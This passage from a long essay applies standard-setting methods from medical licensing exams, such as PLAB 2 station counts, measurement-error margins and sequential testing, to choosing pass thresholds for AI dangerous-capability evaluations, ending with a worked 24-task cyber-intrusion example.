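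Deloitte's human baseline could have supported a better cut because it covered several levels of training. If specialists judged that the middle group, people with degrees in the field but no doctorate, had just enough knowledge to be dangerous, that group's median score would be a borderline-group cut, at least for knowledge.

Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, accept thresholds based on either risk or comparison with a baseline. They say a threshold should be convenient to measure, correspond closely to the threat, and be clear enough for experts to agree on whether a model has reached it. They also want any debate about the threshold to happen during test design. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, likewise calls for developers to set their thresholds before testing. For full credit, the report must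 also briefly justify the score ranges that would indicate that a capability is present or absent.

Anthropic used two bounds on some tests instead of a single cut. Outside partners helped it choose lower and upper bounds for the six computational biology tests, and the models scored clearly below the lower bound on four of them. On the long virology tasks, a score below 50% ruled out the capability, and a score between 50% and the upper threshold of 80% meant more testing was needed. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the two tasks, so neither result ruled out the capability or reached the upper threshold.

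Anthropic didn't explain how the partners arrived at their bounds, but the bounds may reflect disagreement within a panel. If each of the six intrusion specialists rounded their own total up to get a cut, none of them would flag a model that passed three tasks or fewer. One would flag a model that passed four, four would flag a model that passed five, and all six would flag a model that passed six or more.

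## A medical licensing exam that counts stations passed

The closest precedent for a k-of-n rule in professional licensing is PLAB 2, the clinical half of a British test (PLAB) for doctors who trained abroad and want to work in the National Health Service. It consists of practical stations, each with a different medical problem and usually an actor as the patient. This format is called an objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE. One examiner at each station awards up to 12 marks and separately grades the candidate's overall performance there.

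The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates British doctors, uses these marks and grades to calculate a pass mark for each station by borderline regression. It then adds up the station pass marks, plus a margin for measurement error, to get the exam's pass mark. The GMC's *Understanding your results* explains that candidates must reach this total and also pass a minimum number of stations, k.

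### Compensatory and conjunctive rules

Under a compensatory rule, only the total counts, so strong work in one station can make up for weak work in another. Under a conjunctive rule, the candidate must meet each of several requirements. Suppose an exam has 16 stations worth 12 marks each and a cut of 98 marks. A candidate who gets full marks in six stations and 3 out of 12 in the other ten scores 102, which passes under a compensatory rule despite poor work in ten stations. To prevent this, PLAB also requires candidates to pass a minimum number of stations.

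PACES, a clinical exam for hospital physicians, goes further. In early 2024, the pass standard published by JRCPTB, the physicians' training board, required candidates to pass each of seven skills and score at least 126 out of 168 overall. The seven pass marks add up to only 114, so a candidate who barely passed every skill would still fail.

The usual argument for limiting compensation is patient safety, since patients assume that a licensed doctor is competent in more than a handful of situations. Homer and Russell suspect that examiners also want protection against weaknesses in their own exams. Designers plan which skills to cover before the stations are written, and often don't check the finished stations against the plan. Marking schemes can miss things that an examiner notices, which lets some candidates earn marks by imitating a competent doctor. A minimum number of passes offers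 some reassurance, though Homer and Russell leave open how much is justified. They see less need for a minimum when the stations test closely related skills, because the total score and the number of stations passed will then mostly agree.

Each added requirement is another chance for luck to change the result. Onishi (2018) compared rules for a Japanese certification exam in family medicine, using results from 251 candidates. When candidates had to pass all four parts separately, the consistency of the verdicts, measured by kappa, was 0.33. When a high score on one part could make up for a low score on another, the reliability coefficient was 0.86. The two figures are not directly comparable, because kappa tends to be much lower than a reliability coefficient even for the same test, as it was in Brennan and Lee's simulated exam.

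### How reliable a count of stations is

A count also discards information, because passing a station by one mark counts the same as passing it by six. Homer (2023), in *Setting defensible minimum-stations-passed standards in OSCE-type assessments*, measured the loss with data from 442 PLAB 2 exams and about 18,500 candidates. Reliability was 0.73 for the number of stations passed and 0.76 for the total score, so the count seemed almost as reliable.

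An earlier analysis, *Report of Analyses of PLAB Part 2 to the General Medical Council* (Swanson, 2018), was less favourable, with 0.64 for the count and 0.77 for the total across 2,746 candidates. The difference probably comes mostly from the method. Homer's figure for the count describes an underlying scale of ability, before results are reduced to passes and failures, whereas Swanson used the passes and failures themselves. Converting Homer's estimate to Swanson's scale gives roughly 0.65. Swanson's figure is the better guide for a rule that uses the actual count.

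An exam that counts passes must be longer to make up for the lost information. By Swanson's estimates, it would need about 41 stations to reach a reliability of 0.80, the level he cites for high-stakes decisions, compared with 22 for an exam that uses the total score. An AI developer whose graders already award marks on a rubric would lose information in the same way by reducing each task to a pass or a fail.

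Swanson estimated the standard error of the count near the cut at about two stations out of 18, the same as the binomial formula gives. He considered the count too unreliable to decide the result on its own but reliable enough for a secondary requirement.

### Setting the minimum by regression

When Swanson wrote, candidates had to pass at least 11 of the 18 stations. A panel of mostly senior clinicians had chosen that minimum, and it stayed the same whichever stations came up. Homer instead tested four ways of calculating the minimum from each exam's results.

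The simplest method is to copy the percentage from the total-score cut. If candidates need 55% of the marks, they must also pass 55% of the stations, which is 9.9 out of 18 and rounds to 10. Homer rejected this because there is no reason a borderline candidate's share of stations passed should equal their share of marks.

Another option is to set the minimum at the typical number of stations passed by candidates whose totals are close to the cut. Someone then has to decide what "close" means. If it means within half a standard error of measurement of the cut, 12 of the 442 exams had no such candidates, so the method would have produced no minimum for them.

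Homer also tried using logistic regression to estimate the probability that a candidate graded "borderline" would pass each station, then adding up the probabilities. This resembles an Angoff panel's calculation but uses exam results instead of the panel's guesses. The regression failed in about 9% of stations, either because every candidate had passed or because the grades perfectly separated passes from failures.

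The method Homer preferred uses every candidate and always gives an answer. The analyst plots each candidate's number of stations passed against their total score, fits a straight line, and reads off the line's value at the total-score cut c. With α for the line's intercept and β for its slope,

$$k = \lceil \alpha + \beta c \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. In Homer's example, an exam with 35 candidates, the line predicted 9.7 stations at the cut, so the minimum was 10 out of 18. Eleven candidates failed, two of them only because they had passed too few stations.

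The line is steep, with β averaging 1.85 and α −37.9 in more recent exams when both marks and stations are expressed as percentages. A cut of 51% of the marks then corresponds to just over nine stations out of 16, and a cut of 61% to about 12. Using the same percentage for stations as for marks would have added fewer than two stations for that ten-point increase.

Applied to all 442 exams, the method gave minimums of 10 to 13 stations in those with the full 18. It agreed with the panel's choice of 11 in 68% of them. About a quarter of the candidates who failed did so only because they passed too few stations.

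### From a fixed minimum to a varying one

The GMC adopted the regression method in January 2024. By then the exam had 16 stations and a fixed minimum of 10 passes. In 2018, Swanson had suggested adjusting the minimum to each day's stations, though he warned that this might be hard to explain to candidates. Homer (2023) gave a concrete reason for the change in *Influences on scoring and grading in PLAB2*. Stations on writing prescriptions had the lowest average scores, so an exam with more of them was harder. The GMC doesn't routinely tell candidates how many stations they had to pass.

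*A review of the dynamic setting of the stations-to-pass requirement* (Homer, 2026) covers the 549 exams held between January 2024 and November 2025, with 32,234 candidates. In exams with all 16 stations, the minimum number a candidate had to pass was 9 in 51.3% of exams, 10 in 48.1% and 11 in 0.6%. Homer then worked out how the same candidates would have done under the old rule.

| Result | Fixed minimum | Varying minimum |
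|---|---|---|
| Passed | 59.0% | 63.7% |
| Failed on total score only | 3.0% | 5.6% |
| Failed on stations only | 10.6% | 5.9% |
| Failed on both | 27.3% | 24.8% |

The change altered the verdict for 4.7% of candidates. Of these 1,529 people, 1,522 passed under the new rule but would have failed under the old one, and seven failed but would have passed. Most of the effect came from a lower minimum. If the new rule had only corrected for easy and hard exams around the same average standard, many more candidates would have changed from a pass to a fail. The regression line predicted an average of 9.0 stations at the cut, so the old fixed minimum of 10 was about one station more than the typical borderline candidate passed.

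Hankins, Homer and Caballero (2024), in *Assessing a dynamic method of setting the conjunctive standard*, had tested the method on three months of earlier results. According to Homer, they predicted a rise in the pass rate from 61% to 64%, which was fairly close to what happened.

None of this shows that the changed verdicts were right. The review compares two rules on the same exam results and has no independent evidence of which candidates were competent, such as how they later performed at work. Homer, who devised the method with Russell and has advised the GMC as a paid consultant, takes it as a good sign that similar numbers of candidates now fail on each requirement alone. This is weak evidence because the regression line passes through the point where the two cuts meet. That tends to balance the two groups whenever the total-score cut is fairly near the middle of the candidates' scores,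 whether or not the cut is correct. In the older data, where many more candidates reached the required total, the same method failed 5.3% on stations alone and 2.5% on the total alone.

The total-score cut may also have been too high. Homer (2022), in *Pass/fail decisions and standards*, adjusted the marks and grades from the 442 older exams for differences in examiners' strictness and found that the adjusted cuts were about three percentage points lower. With the regression method's slope of 1.85, a total-score cut three points too high would raise k by nearly one station out of 16.

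### Adjusting k when the tasks change

A fixed k sets a different standard whenever the tasks change. In the 16-station exams, the predicted number of stations passed at the cut ranged from 8.2 to 10.5. If stations are independent and equally difficult, a borderline candidate would pass at least 10 about 26% of the time in the hardest of these exams and 70% of the time in the easiest. Some of the range comes from error in the fitted lines, so the real differences are probably smaller.

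The new rule isn't perfectly even, because k has to be rounded up to a whole number. If the line predicts 8.99 stations, k is 9, and a borderline candidate reaches it 60% of the time. If it predicts 9.01, k is 10, and the chance drops to 41%. Since the average prediction is almost exactly nine, many exams fall close to this jump. Any short battery has the same problem.

The same thing happens in AI testing when developers replace tasks that have leaked or become too easy. In the ten-task example from the Angoff method, the panel expected the borderline model to pass 4.6 tasks, and the five-of-ten rule flagged it 53% of the time. If the developer replaces the two easiest tasks, rated 0.80 and 0.70, with harder ones rated 0.25 and 0.15, the expected number falls to 3.5. If the cut stays at five, the rule flags the same borderline model only 23% of the time, so the standard has been relaxed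 without anyone deciding to relax it. Lowering the cut to four brings the rate back to 49%.

Removing a task also makes a fixed cut harder to reach. The GMC drops stations that worked badly, around 1% of them according to *PLAB External Examiner Report 2025* (Cope and Cullen, 2025). Under the old rule, candidates still needed 10 passes when one of the 16 stations was dropped, so the required share rose from 62.5% to 66.7%. The GMC now recalculates the minimum for the remaining stations. Similarly, a developer who excludes a broken task from a ten-task battery but keeps the cut at five makes a flag less likely.

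Developers can't simply copy the regression, however, because it needs many candidates. PLAB exams have a median of 62. Homer, Fuller and Hallam (2020), in *Setting defensible standards in small cohort OSCEs*, note that even borderline regression within stations is considered problematic with fewer than about 50 candidates. Swanson found that pass marks for the same station could differ considerably from day to day, partly because one or two odd judgements can tilt a line fitted to about 33 candidates. A developer who used older models and training checkpoints as candidates would need some on both sides of the cut.

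Another difficulty is that the GMC calculates k after the exam. One candidate among 62 has little influence on the line, but with only a few models, the one under test could noticeably shift its own threshold. A developer would need to fit the line to other models' results and fix k before testing the new model.

The regression also requires a cut on the total score to be set separately, because it only converts that cut into a number of stations. A developer who has only passes and failures has no total to start from, and one with a justified cut on the total may not need the count, since the total is more reliable. Most developers would find it more practical to have the panel estimate the borderline model's chance of passing each new task and add up the chances again, as in the example. Running a few older models on both the old and new tasks would help check whether the panel has judged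 the change in difficulty correctly.

A dangerous-capability test also shouldn't adopt PLAB's two requirements unchanged. Flagging a model only if it meets both would miss more dangerous models. As with the four biology benchmarks, a model that is strong on only some of the tasks may still give an attacker enough help. The cautious version would flag a model that meets either requirement. The choice makes a considerable difference, since 63.7% of the PLAB candidates met both requirements and 75.2% met at least one.

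## Adjusting the cut when one error costs more

An expert panel sets the cut near the borderline model's expected score, so the rule misses that model about half the time. That would be reasonable if a miss and a false alarm were equally bad. If a miss is worse, the cut should be lower, by an amount that depends on how much worse it is.

### The decision rule

Suppose that after seeing the test results, a developer believes the model is dangerous with probability π. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1−π)C_false alarm, because the flag is a mistake only if the model is harmless. Leaving it unflagged has an expected cost of πC_miss. Flagging is therefore the cheaper choice when

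$$\pi > \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}}+C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

The probability cutoff depends only on the ratio between the harms of the two errors, each measured as the extra harm compared with the correct decision. If the two errors are equally harmful, the developer should flag a model that is more likely than not to be dangerous. If a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the developer should flag a model whose probability of being dangerous is above 9.1%. If a miss does a hundred times as much harm, the cutoff is 1.0%.

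Turning this into a cut requires a base rate and a measure of how much each score changes the odds of danger. If tasks are independent, and harmless models pass each one with probability 0.3 and dangerous models with probability 0.7, each pass multiplies the odds of danger by 7/3 and each failure divides them by 7/3. A score of four out of ten therefore divides the odds by 5.4. If the tasks have a correlation of 0.2, the same score divides them by only 1.6.

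The table shows the lowest score out of ten that justifies a flag.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Flag if π exceeds | Base rate 10%, independent | Base rate 10%, ρ = 0.2 | Base rate 50%, independent | Base rate 50%, ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 7 | 9 | 5 or 6 | 5 or 6 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

When tasks are correlated, the score is weaker evidence, so the base rate and the costs have more influence on the best cut. In the bottom right-hand corner, they alone determine the decision. Even a model that fails all ten tasks has a 3.5% chance of being dangerous, so the developer should flag every model and doesn't need to run the test. *Using ROC Analysis to Refine Cut Scores Following a Standard Setting Process* (2024) varies the same two factors, the cost ratio and the prevalence of positive cases, in simulated 40-question exams.

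In *Computing the Expected Proportions of Misclassified Examinees*, Rudner suggests that policy makers use expected error counts to judge whether a better test is worth its price. For 1,000 models with a base rate of 10%, a cut at five, and misses weighted ten times as heavily as false alarms, the expected errors are equivalent to 183 false alarms if tasks are independent and 407 if ρ = 0.2. Flagging every model would produce 900 false alarms. Removing the correlation would therefore be worth up to 224 false alarms.

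Nobody can estimate precisely how much worse one error is than the other, but the developer controls part of the difference by choosing what a flag leads to. A mistaken flag does little harm if it only leads to more testing, which justifies a low cut. It does far more harm if it stops a release, so a developer could reasonably use a higher cut for that decision on the same battery.

### Moving the cut by a standard error

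Exam boards seldom state a cost ratio. Many of them shift the pass mark by a multiple of the standard error of measurement (SEM), which they calculate from the standard deviation of candidates' scores, s, and the exam's reliability, r:

$$SEM = s\sqrt{1-r}.$$

PLAB adds one SEM to the sum of its station pass marks. Those pass marks are already slightly strict, as Homer describes, because they correspond to a grade of 1.2, where 1 means borderline. The University of Aberdeen's *MBChB OSCE passmark* (2021) sets a similar rule for medical students, adding one "root mean square error" for the whole exam to the total pass mark without changing the individual station marks. Students must also pass two thirds of the stations.

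With normally distributed errors, a candidate exactly on the borderline passes half the time if the board makes no adjustment, 16% of the time if it raises the cut by one SEM, and 2% of the time if it raises it by two. Raising the cut protects patients, but Pell, Fuller and colleagues (2013) point out in *Advancing the OSCE* that it also fails more barely competent candidates who had a bad day.

In a dangerous-capability test, the danger is that a capable model scores low, so the developer should subtract the margin. Suppose a panel expects the borderline model to pass 4.6 of ten equally difficult tasks. If the tasks are independent, the SEM is 1.58 tasks, and subtracting it gives a cut of 3.0. With that cut, the test flags the borderline model 91% of the time. But if ρ is 0.2, the true SEM is 2.64, and the same cut flags the model only 75% of the time. Subtracting 2.64 instead gives a cut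 of two, which raises the chance of a flag to 86%.

A dispute over the exam for British family doctors shows how an understated SEM can lower a pass mark. Candidates see 12 simulated patients, and the examiner at each consultation scores them in three domains. *Marking and results for the SCA* (2025) confirms that the Royal College of General Practitioners calculates reliability from the domain scores. Pulse's *MRCGP assessment pass mark too low, academics tell GMC* (2025) reports a complaint from a group of assessment specialists that this treats 36 scores as independent when they come from only 12 consultations. The specialists said this inflated the reliability, made the SEM too small, and set the pass mark two or three marks too low. They estimated that more than 150 extra candidates pass each year as a result. The college called its method "robust and evidence-based", and the General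 Medical Council (GMC) said it was looking into the complaint.

The critics' reasoning is sound if the three scores from one consultation tend to be too high or too low together. For example, if the scores had a correlation of 0.5 among equally able candidates, the true SEM would be about 1.4 times the calculated one. In the doctors' exam, an understated SEM lets more of the unfit candidates pass. In a capability test, it leaves the cut too high, so more of the dangerous models go unflagged.

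#### Is the adjustment a disguised policy choice?

Some specialists object to making such adjustments routinely. Measurement error is as likely to raise a score as to lower it, so it alone gives no reason to move a cut in one direction. The justification is a belief that one error is worse, and calling the margin a correction for measurement error hides that belief. In *Standard Setting, Cut-Scores, and Incorrect Decisions* (James and Stone, 2011), Stone argues that examiners "cannot be slaves to calculations". Anyone who lowers a cut should be able to say which knowledge or skills candidates will no longer need, and whether that loss is acceptable. *Policy Makers in Standard Setting* (2020), a slide deck from the exam consultancy Alpine Testing, counts even always adopting the panel's average as a policy decision.

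The margin a board adds to its cut implies how it weighs the two errors. Suppose that, before the exam, a candidate's true score was equally likely to lie anywhere near the borderline. A candidate who scores one SEM above the borderline then has an 84% chance of being competent. A board that puts its cut there is acting as if passing an unfit candidate were 5.3 times as bad as failing a fit one (0.84/0.16). A margin of two SEMs implies a ratio of 43, and three SEMs a ratio of about 740. A ratio of 10 calls for a margin of 1.3 SEMs, and a ratio of 100 for 2.3.

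Defenders of the adjustment can reply that leaving the cut alone is also a policy choice, because it treats the two errors as equally bad. An argument about content can't replace the margin either, because two tests of the same skills may differ in reliability and so need different margins. In *The practical value of the standard error of measurement*, Hays, Sen Gupta and Vietch grouped borderline medical students by how many SEMs they were from the pass mark and followed their progress. They found the SEM useful for making defensible decisions that protect patients.

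The objection is a convincing complaint about secrecy, but it doesn't justify keeping the cut at the borderline. A developer can answer it by publishing the panel's borderline score, the margin and the cost ratio separately. The margin encourages the developer to build a less noisy battery, because a noisier one needs a lower cut, which means more false alarms. It also creates an incentive to understate the SEM, so someone outside the company should check the figure.

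### Capping misses with ten tasks

A regulator who doesn't want to specify how much worse a miss is than a false alarm could limit the miss rate instead. Suppose the rule is allowed to miss a model with a success probability of 0.7 at most 5% of the time. The developer then chooses the highest cut that meets this limit, to keep false alarms down.

| Cut | Miss at 0.7, independent | False alarm at 0.3, independent | Miss at 0.7, ρ = 0.2 | False alarm at 0.3, ρ = 0.2 |
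|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.1% | 97.2% | 0.6% | 83.4% |
| 2 | under 0.1% | 85.1% | 2.3% | 66.4% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 61.7% | 5.4% | 50.9% |
| 4 | 1.1% | 35.0% | 10.3% | 37.4% |
| 5 | 4.7% | 15.0% | 17.1% | 26.1% |
| 6 | 15.0% | 4.7% | 26.1% | 17.1% |

If the tasks are independent, the cut can be five, with a false-alarm rate of 15%. With ρ = 0.2 under the beta-binomial model, the cut has to fall to two, and the rule then flags 66% of harmless models. It also flags a very weak model, with a success probability of 0.1, about a quarter of the time. Relaxing the limit slightly, to 5.4%, would allow a cut of three, but the rule would still flag half of all harmless models.

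No cut on this battery can therefore meet the target without too many false alarms. Adding more tasks on the same simulated network wouldn't be enough, because even if the developer knew the model's pass rate there exactly, holding misses to 5% would mean a false-alarm rate of about 42%. The developer needs different evidence and a way to defer the final verdict until it is available.

### An undecided zone

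With separate rule-out and rule-in thresholds, a developer can postpone the verdict on models that score in between. The decision rule shows how wide this zone should be. Suppose a further test costs T and would settle the question. It is worth running if T is less than the expected cost of flagging the model now and also less than the expected cost of not flagging it, which means that

$$\frac{T}{C_{\text{miss}}} < \pi < 1-\frac{T}{C_{\text{false alarm}}}.$$

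If the developer counts a miss as equal to ten false alarms and a further test as equal to 0.3 of a false alarm, it should keep testing whenever π is between 3% and 70%. At a base rate of 10%, with ten independent tasks, only scores of five and six fall in that range, and 16% of models need the further test. With ρ = 0.2, scores from three to nine fall in the range, and 53% of models need the further test. A developer using a correlated battery should therefore budget for the further test from the start.

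Anthropic's 50% and 80% thresholds for the long virology tasks formed such a zone. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one task, above the zone, and 0.72 on the other, inside it. Anthropic did not state a rule for combining the two results. The higher result should count if a hazard needs only one of the two skills, and the lower should count if it needs both.

The bioweapon planning trial also had two limits. Anthropic considered the risk acceptable up to a ratio of 2.8, while a ratio of 5 would have meant significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was 2.53, below both limits, but Anthropic treated the result as inconclusive.

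A margin of one standard error would have led to the same decision. The groups had only 8 to 10 participants, and Anthropic reported average scores of 63% ± 13% with Opus 4 and 25% ± 13% without it. If the ± figures are standard deviations among participants, which is the most favourable reading, and each group had nine people, the standard error of the ratio is about 0.47. Subtracting that from 2.8 lowers the rule-out limit to 2.33, which leaves Opus 4 undecided but still rules out Sonnet 4, whose ratio was 1.70. A rule written in advance could therefore have produced both of the verdicts that Anthropic reached by judgement.

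A developer also needs a default for models it hasn't yet classified by the release date. If misses are the worse error, the default should be to apply the stronger safeguards provisionally, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. Without a default, a developer could release a dangerous model with ordinary safeguards because the second test wasn't finished in time.

### A second stage of testing

Some medical schools run their clinical exams in two stages. Every student takes the first, and those who do well enough are finished. The rest take more stations, and the examiners judge them on their results from both stages.

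At Leeds, the old exam's pass mark was one standard error of measurement (SEM) above the sum of the station pass marks. When the school introduced a second stage in 2011, it raised the first-stage mark to two SEMs above the sum. Pell and colleagues report that 197 of 228 students reached the new mark in 16 stations, and the other 31 took nine more stations. Fifteen of those 31 would probably have failed the old exam, but nine of them passed the full sequence. Of the 16 who would probably have passed the old exam, one failed the full sequence. The school's final design has 12 stations in each stage. Pell and colleagues estimated that this would raise reliability from 0.75 under the old exam to 0.80 for students who take both stages, and cut the yearly cost from £124,000 to about £95,000.

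In *The benefits of sequential testing*, Homer, Fuller and Pell (2017) looked at two later year groups, in which 28 students would have failed if the exam had been the first stage alone. Fifteen of them passed the full sequence, while two students who would have passed on the first stage alone failed the full sequence. Homer and colleagues estimated that a single exam misclassifies 2% to 4% of students. That estimate treats the result of the full sequence as correct, though the full sequence also misclassifies some students.

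Aberdeen requires an even wider margin. Under the University of Aberdeen's *SOP for sequential OSCE year 5* (2021), students first take 12 stations. They can skip the second stage only if they score more than three root mean square errors above the pass mark and pass at least eight stations. Everyone else takes nine more. Neither school fails anyone after the first stage. Wrongly passing a student is the worse error, so an early pass requires especially strong evidence.

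In a capability test, the early exit should be for models that score far below the cut. With ten tasks and the panel's borderline score of 4.6, a margin of two SEMs would clear models that pass at most one task if the tasks are independent. With ρ = 0.2, two SEMs below 4.6 is less than zero, so even a model that fails every task has to go on to the second stage.

*Sequential Objective Structured Clinical Examination based on item response theory in Iran* compares 12 possible first stages with a full exam. The best two used a strict cut and stations that separated strong students sharply from weak ones. They passed nobody who had failed the full exam, and they saved more than 30% of the cost. Picking the best two of 12 after seeing the results makes them look somewhat better than they would on new students, but the choice of stations is still worth copying, and a developer could do so by starting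 with the tasks that best separate weak models from strong ones.

#### Similar tasks repeat the error

A second stage helps much less if it shares the first stage's peculiarities. Suppose ρ is 0.2 and the five-of-ten rule has missed the dangerous model, whose success probability is 0.7. The rule will miss it again 59% of the time if the ten new tasks use the same simulated network, but only 17% of the time if they use an unrelated one. The first miss probably happened because the network didn't suit the model, and more tasks on that network would have the same problem.

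The pooled results show the same thing. The next table gives the highest cut that keeps misses at or below 5% when ρ is 0.2 within each network and zero between networks.

| Battery | Cut | Miss at 0.7 | False alarm at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks on one network | 2 | 2.3% | 66.4% |
| 20 tasks on one network | 5 | 3.3% | 55.7% |
| 20 tasks on two networks | 8 | 4.1% | 31.7% |
| 40 tasks on four networks | 20 | 4.9% | 7.0% |

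Adding ten tasks on the original network reduces false alarms by about 11 percentage points, while adding ten on a new network reduces them by about 35. With four networks, the test finally meets the target with few false alarms. This assumes that nothing else, such as a shared grader, links the networks.

The choice of which models to retest also affects the error rates. Retesting only flagged models can overturn false alarms, but it raises the miss rate from 17% to 31% if the five-of-ten rule must flag a model on both of two unrelated networks. Retesting only unflagged models, and flagging any that reach five the second time, reduces misses to 2.9% but raises false alarms to 45%. Judging every retested model on its combined score avoids creating a second opportunity for either kind of error.

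Homer and colleagues insist that examiners plan the content of both stages together, so that the second covers a wider range of topics. Tight schedules are another reason to plan ahead. They report that Canada's medical licensing body abandoned a two-stage exam after one sitting because of tight timelines and the logistics of testing across a large country. An AI developer that starts building a second network only after an unclear first result would probably not finish it before the release date.

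### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

Testers can also decide after every task whether to continue, using a sequential test that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The tester tracks the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the results so far would be for a dangerous model than for a harmless one. For a target false-alarm rate α and a target miss rate β, the tester flags the model once the ratio reaches (1−β)/α, clears it once the ratio falls to β/(1−α), and otherwise gives it another task.

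With both targets at 5%, the limits are 19 and 1/19. For independent tasks and the usual two models, the test therefore stops as soon as the numbers of passes and failures differ by four. Each error rate is then 3.3%, and the test takes about nine tasks on average. A fixed-length test needs 19 tasks to reach error rates that low.

When all the tasks are on one network and ρ = 0.2, the same stopping rule misses the dangerous model 20% of the time. If the network doesn't suit the model, the model fails a run of early tasks, and the rule counts each failure as independent evidence. A likelihood ratio that correctly accounts for the correlation would prevent this false confidence but leave many models undecided. Even if evaluators knew each model's exact pass rate on that network, they could clear only about a quarter of harmless models. The efficient approach is to treat each new network as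 the next step in the sequence and stop when the combined evidence is strong enough.

The US nursing exam uses a related method. NCLEX's *Computerized Adaptive Testing (CAT)* explains that the computer re-estimates the candidate's ability after every answer and chooses the next question to match. The exam stops when there is 95% certainty that the candidate is above or below the passing standard. Candidates close to the standard continue to the maximum number of questions, and their result then depends only on the final estimate. Candidates who run out of time before answering the minimum number automatically fail.

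A dangerous-capability test would need different stopping rules. Being 95% certain that a model is harmless leaves a 5% chance that it is dangerous. That is low enough to clear the model if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, but if a miss is a hundred times as bad, the limit is 1%. A developer also doesn't need to be 95% certain that a model is dangerous before flagging it. If the test reaches its maximum length without a decision, the developer should flag the model, even if the final estimate is slightly below the borderline. The developer should also flag a model whose test breaks off early, just as a nursing candidate who answers too few questions fails.

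## A threshold designed from start to finish

Suppose a developer is about to release a model and wants to know whether it would let ordinary programmers break into company networks. The developer has built 24 software-security tasks in eight families of three. The tasks in a family share a simulated system, and one program checks the results of all 24. The example is invented, but its size and assumptions are realistic.

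### The tasks and the borderline model

Gekker and colleagues recommend designing a safety test in a fixed order. Designers first settle which decision depends on the test, then describe the threat, identify the capabilities that attackers lack, and finally decide what level of capability is dangerous. In their example, the threat is software developers who attack the critical infrastructure they work for. The list of capabilities excludes scouting the target from outside, because insiders already know the target. The threshold is writing code that spreads through the network and causes damage 10% of the time.

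The decision here is whether the model needs restricted access. With standard tools, the borderline model is just capable enough to get a programmer without security training into a company network that is maintained but not specially hardened. This attacker can practice on a private copy of the software, so a task counts as passed if any of five attempts succeeds.

A panel of specialists then uses the Angoff procedure to estimate the borderline model's chance of passing each task. The panellists have to use the test's definition of a pass. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on 20% of single attempts passes the task 67% of the time, so panellists who estimate the chance of success on a single attempt would set the cut much too low.

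| Family | Average estimate per task | Expected passes out of three |
|---|---|---|
| Web applications | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| Cloud access settings | 0.65 | 1.95 |
| Unpatched servers | 0.60 | 1.80 |
| Logins and passwords | 0.55 | 1.65 |
| Moving between machines | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Programs without source code | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| Memory errors | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| Weak encryption | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Total | 0.50 | 12.0 |

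The preliminary cut is therefore 12. Gekker and colleagues advise some overlap between tasks, so that one lucky or unlucky result doesn't mislead anyone. Three tasks per family provide that overlap, but the overlap also makes results within a family correlated.

### Error rates for each cut

The developer has too few tasks to measure the correlation, so it has to assume a range. Its central assumption is a correlation of 0.3 within families. It also assumes that the shared checking program and settings either raise or lower the model's success probability on every task by 0.1, with equal chances. For a model with an average success probability of 0.3 or 0.7, that shift creates a correlation of about 0.05 between families and raises the correlation within families to 0.33. The effective number of tasks is then nine.

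A short program can calculate the error rates.

1. Choose the model's average success probability p, and start with the lower rate, u = p − 0.1.
2. Use the beta-binomial formula with n = 3, success probability u and ρ = 0.3 to find g(j), the probability of passing j tasks in a family. For u = 0.4, the probabilities of zero, one, two and three passes are 0.339, 0.279, 0.225 and 0.157.
3. Start with a total of zero passes and add one family at a time. If $f_{m-1}(x)$ is the probability of x passes in the first m − 1 families, then

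$$f_m(x) = \sum_{j=0}^{3} f_{m-1}(x-j)\,g(j).$$

4. After eight families, add up the probabilities of all totals at or above the cut.
5. Repeat with u = p + 0.1 and average the two results.

The third step applies the Lord–Wingersky recursion to families instead of single tasks. As a check, a model with p = 0.3 should reach 12 passes 0.8% of the time at the lower rate and 26.4% of the time at the higher one, for an average of 13.6%. The calculation gives every task the same success probability, as if the designers had drawn the tasks from a large pool.

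The table compares the central assumption with independence. The harmless model has a success probability of 0.3, the borderline model 0.5 and the clearly dangerous model 0.7.

| Cut | Miss at 0.7, independent | False alarm at 0.3, independent | Miss at 0.7, central | Miss at 0.5, central | False alarm at 0.3, central |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | under 0.1% | 43.5% | 0.6% | 13.2% | 44.5% |
| 9 | under 0.1% | 27.5% | 1.4% | 19.8% | 35.5% |
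| 10 | 0.1% | 15.3% | 2.9% | 27.6% | 27.2% |
| 11 | 0.4% | 7.4% | 5.2% | 36.3% | 19.8% |
| 12 | 1.2% | 3.1% | 8.7% | 45.4% | 13.6% |
| 13 | 3.1% | 1.2% | 13.6% | 54.6% | 8.7% |
| 14 | 7.4% | 0.4% | 19.8% | 63.7% | 5.2% |
| 15 | 15.3% | 0.1% | 27.2% | 72.4% | 2.9% |

If the developer only had to keep misses of the clearly dangerous model below 5%, the cut could be 13 with independent tasks but no higher than 10 under the central assumption. Most of that difference comes from the common shift. If tasks were correlated only within families, a cut of 12 would still meet the limit, with 3.8% misses and 7.2% false alarms.

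### Rule-out and rule-in points

A single cutoff of 10 would still miss the borderline model more than a quarter of the time, and that model counts as dangerous by definition. The developer therefore uses two cutoffs with an undecided zone between them. The developer requires the test to clear the clearly dangerous model at most 1% of the time and the borderline model at most 15% of the time, and to flag the harmless model outright at most 5% of the time.

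Under the central assumption, the test clears models that pass seven tasks or fewer and flags those that pass 15 or more. Models in between go to a second stage with new families and a different checking program, and the developer restricts access to them in the meantime. The second stage is needed for 42% of harmless models, 59% of borderline ones and 27% of clearly dangerous ones.

The next table keeps the three limits fixed and changes the assumptions.

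| Correlation within families | Common shift | Clear | Undecided | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0–8 | 9–11 | 12–24 |
| 0.3 | none | 0–8 | 9–12 | 13–24 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0–7 | 8–14 | 15–24 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0–6 | 7–14 | 15–24 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0–5 | 6–16 | 17–24 |

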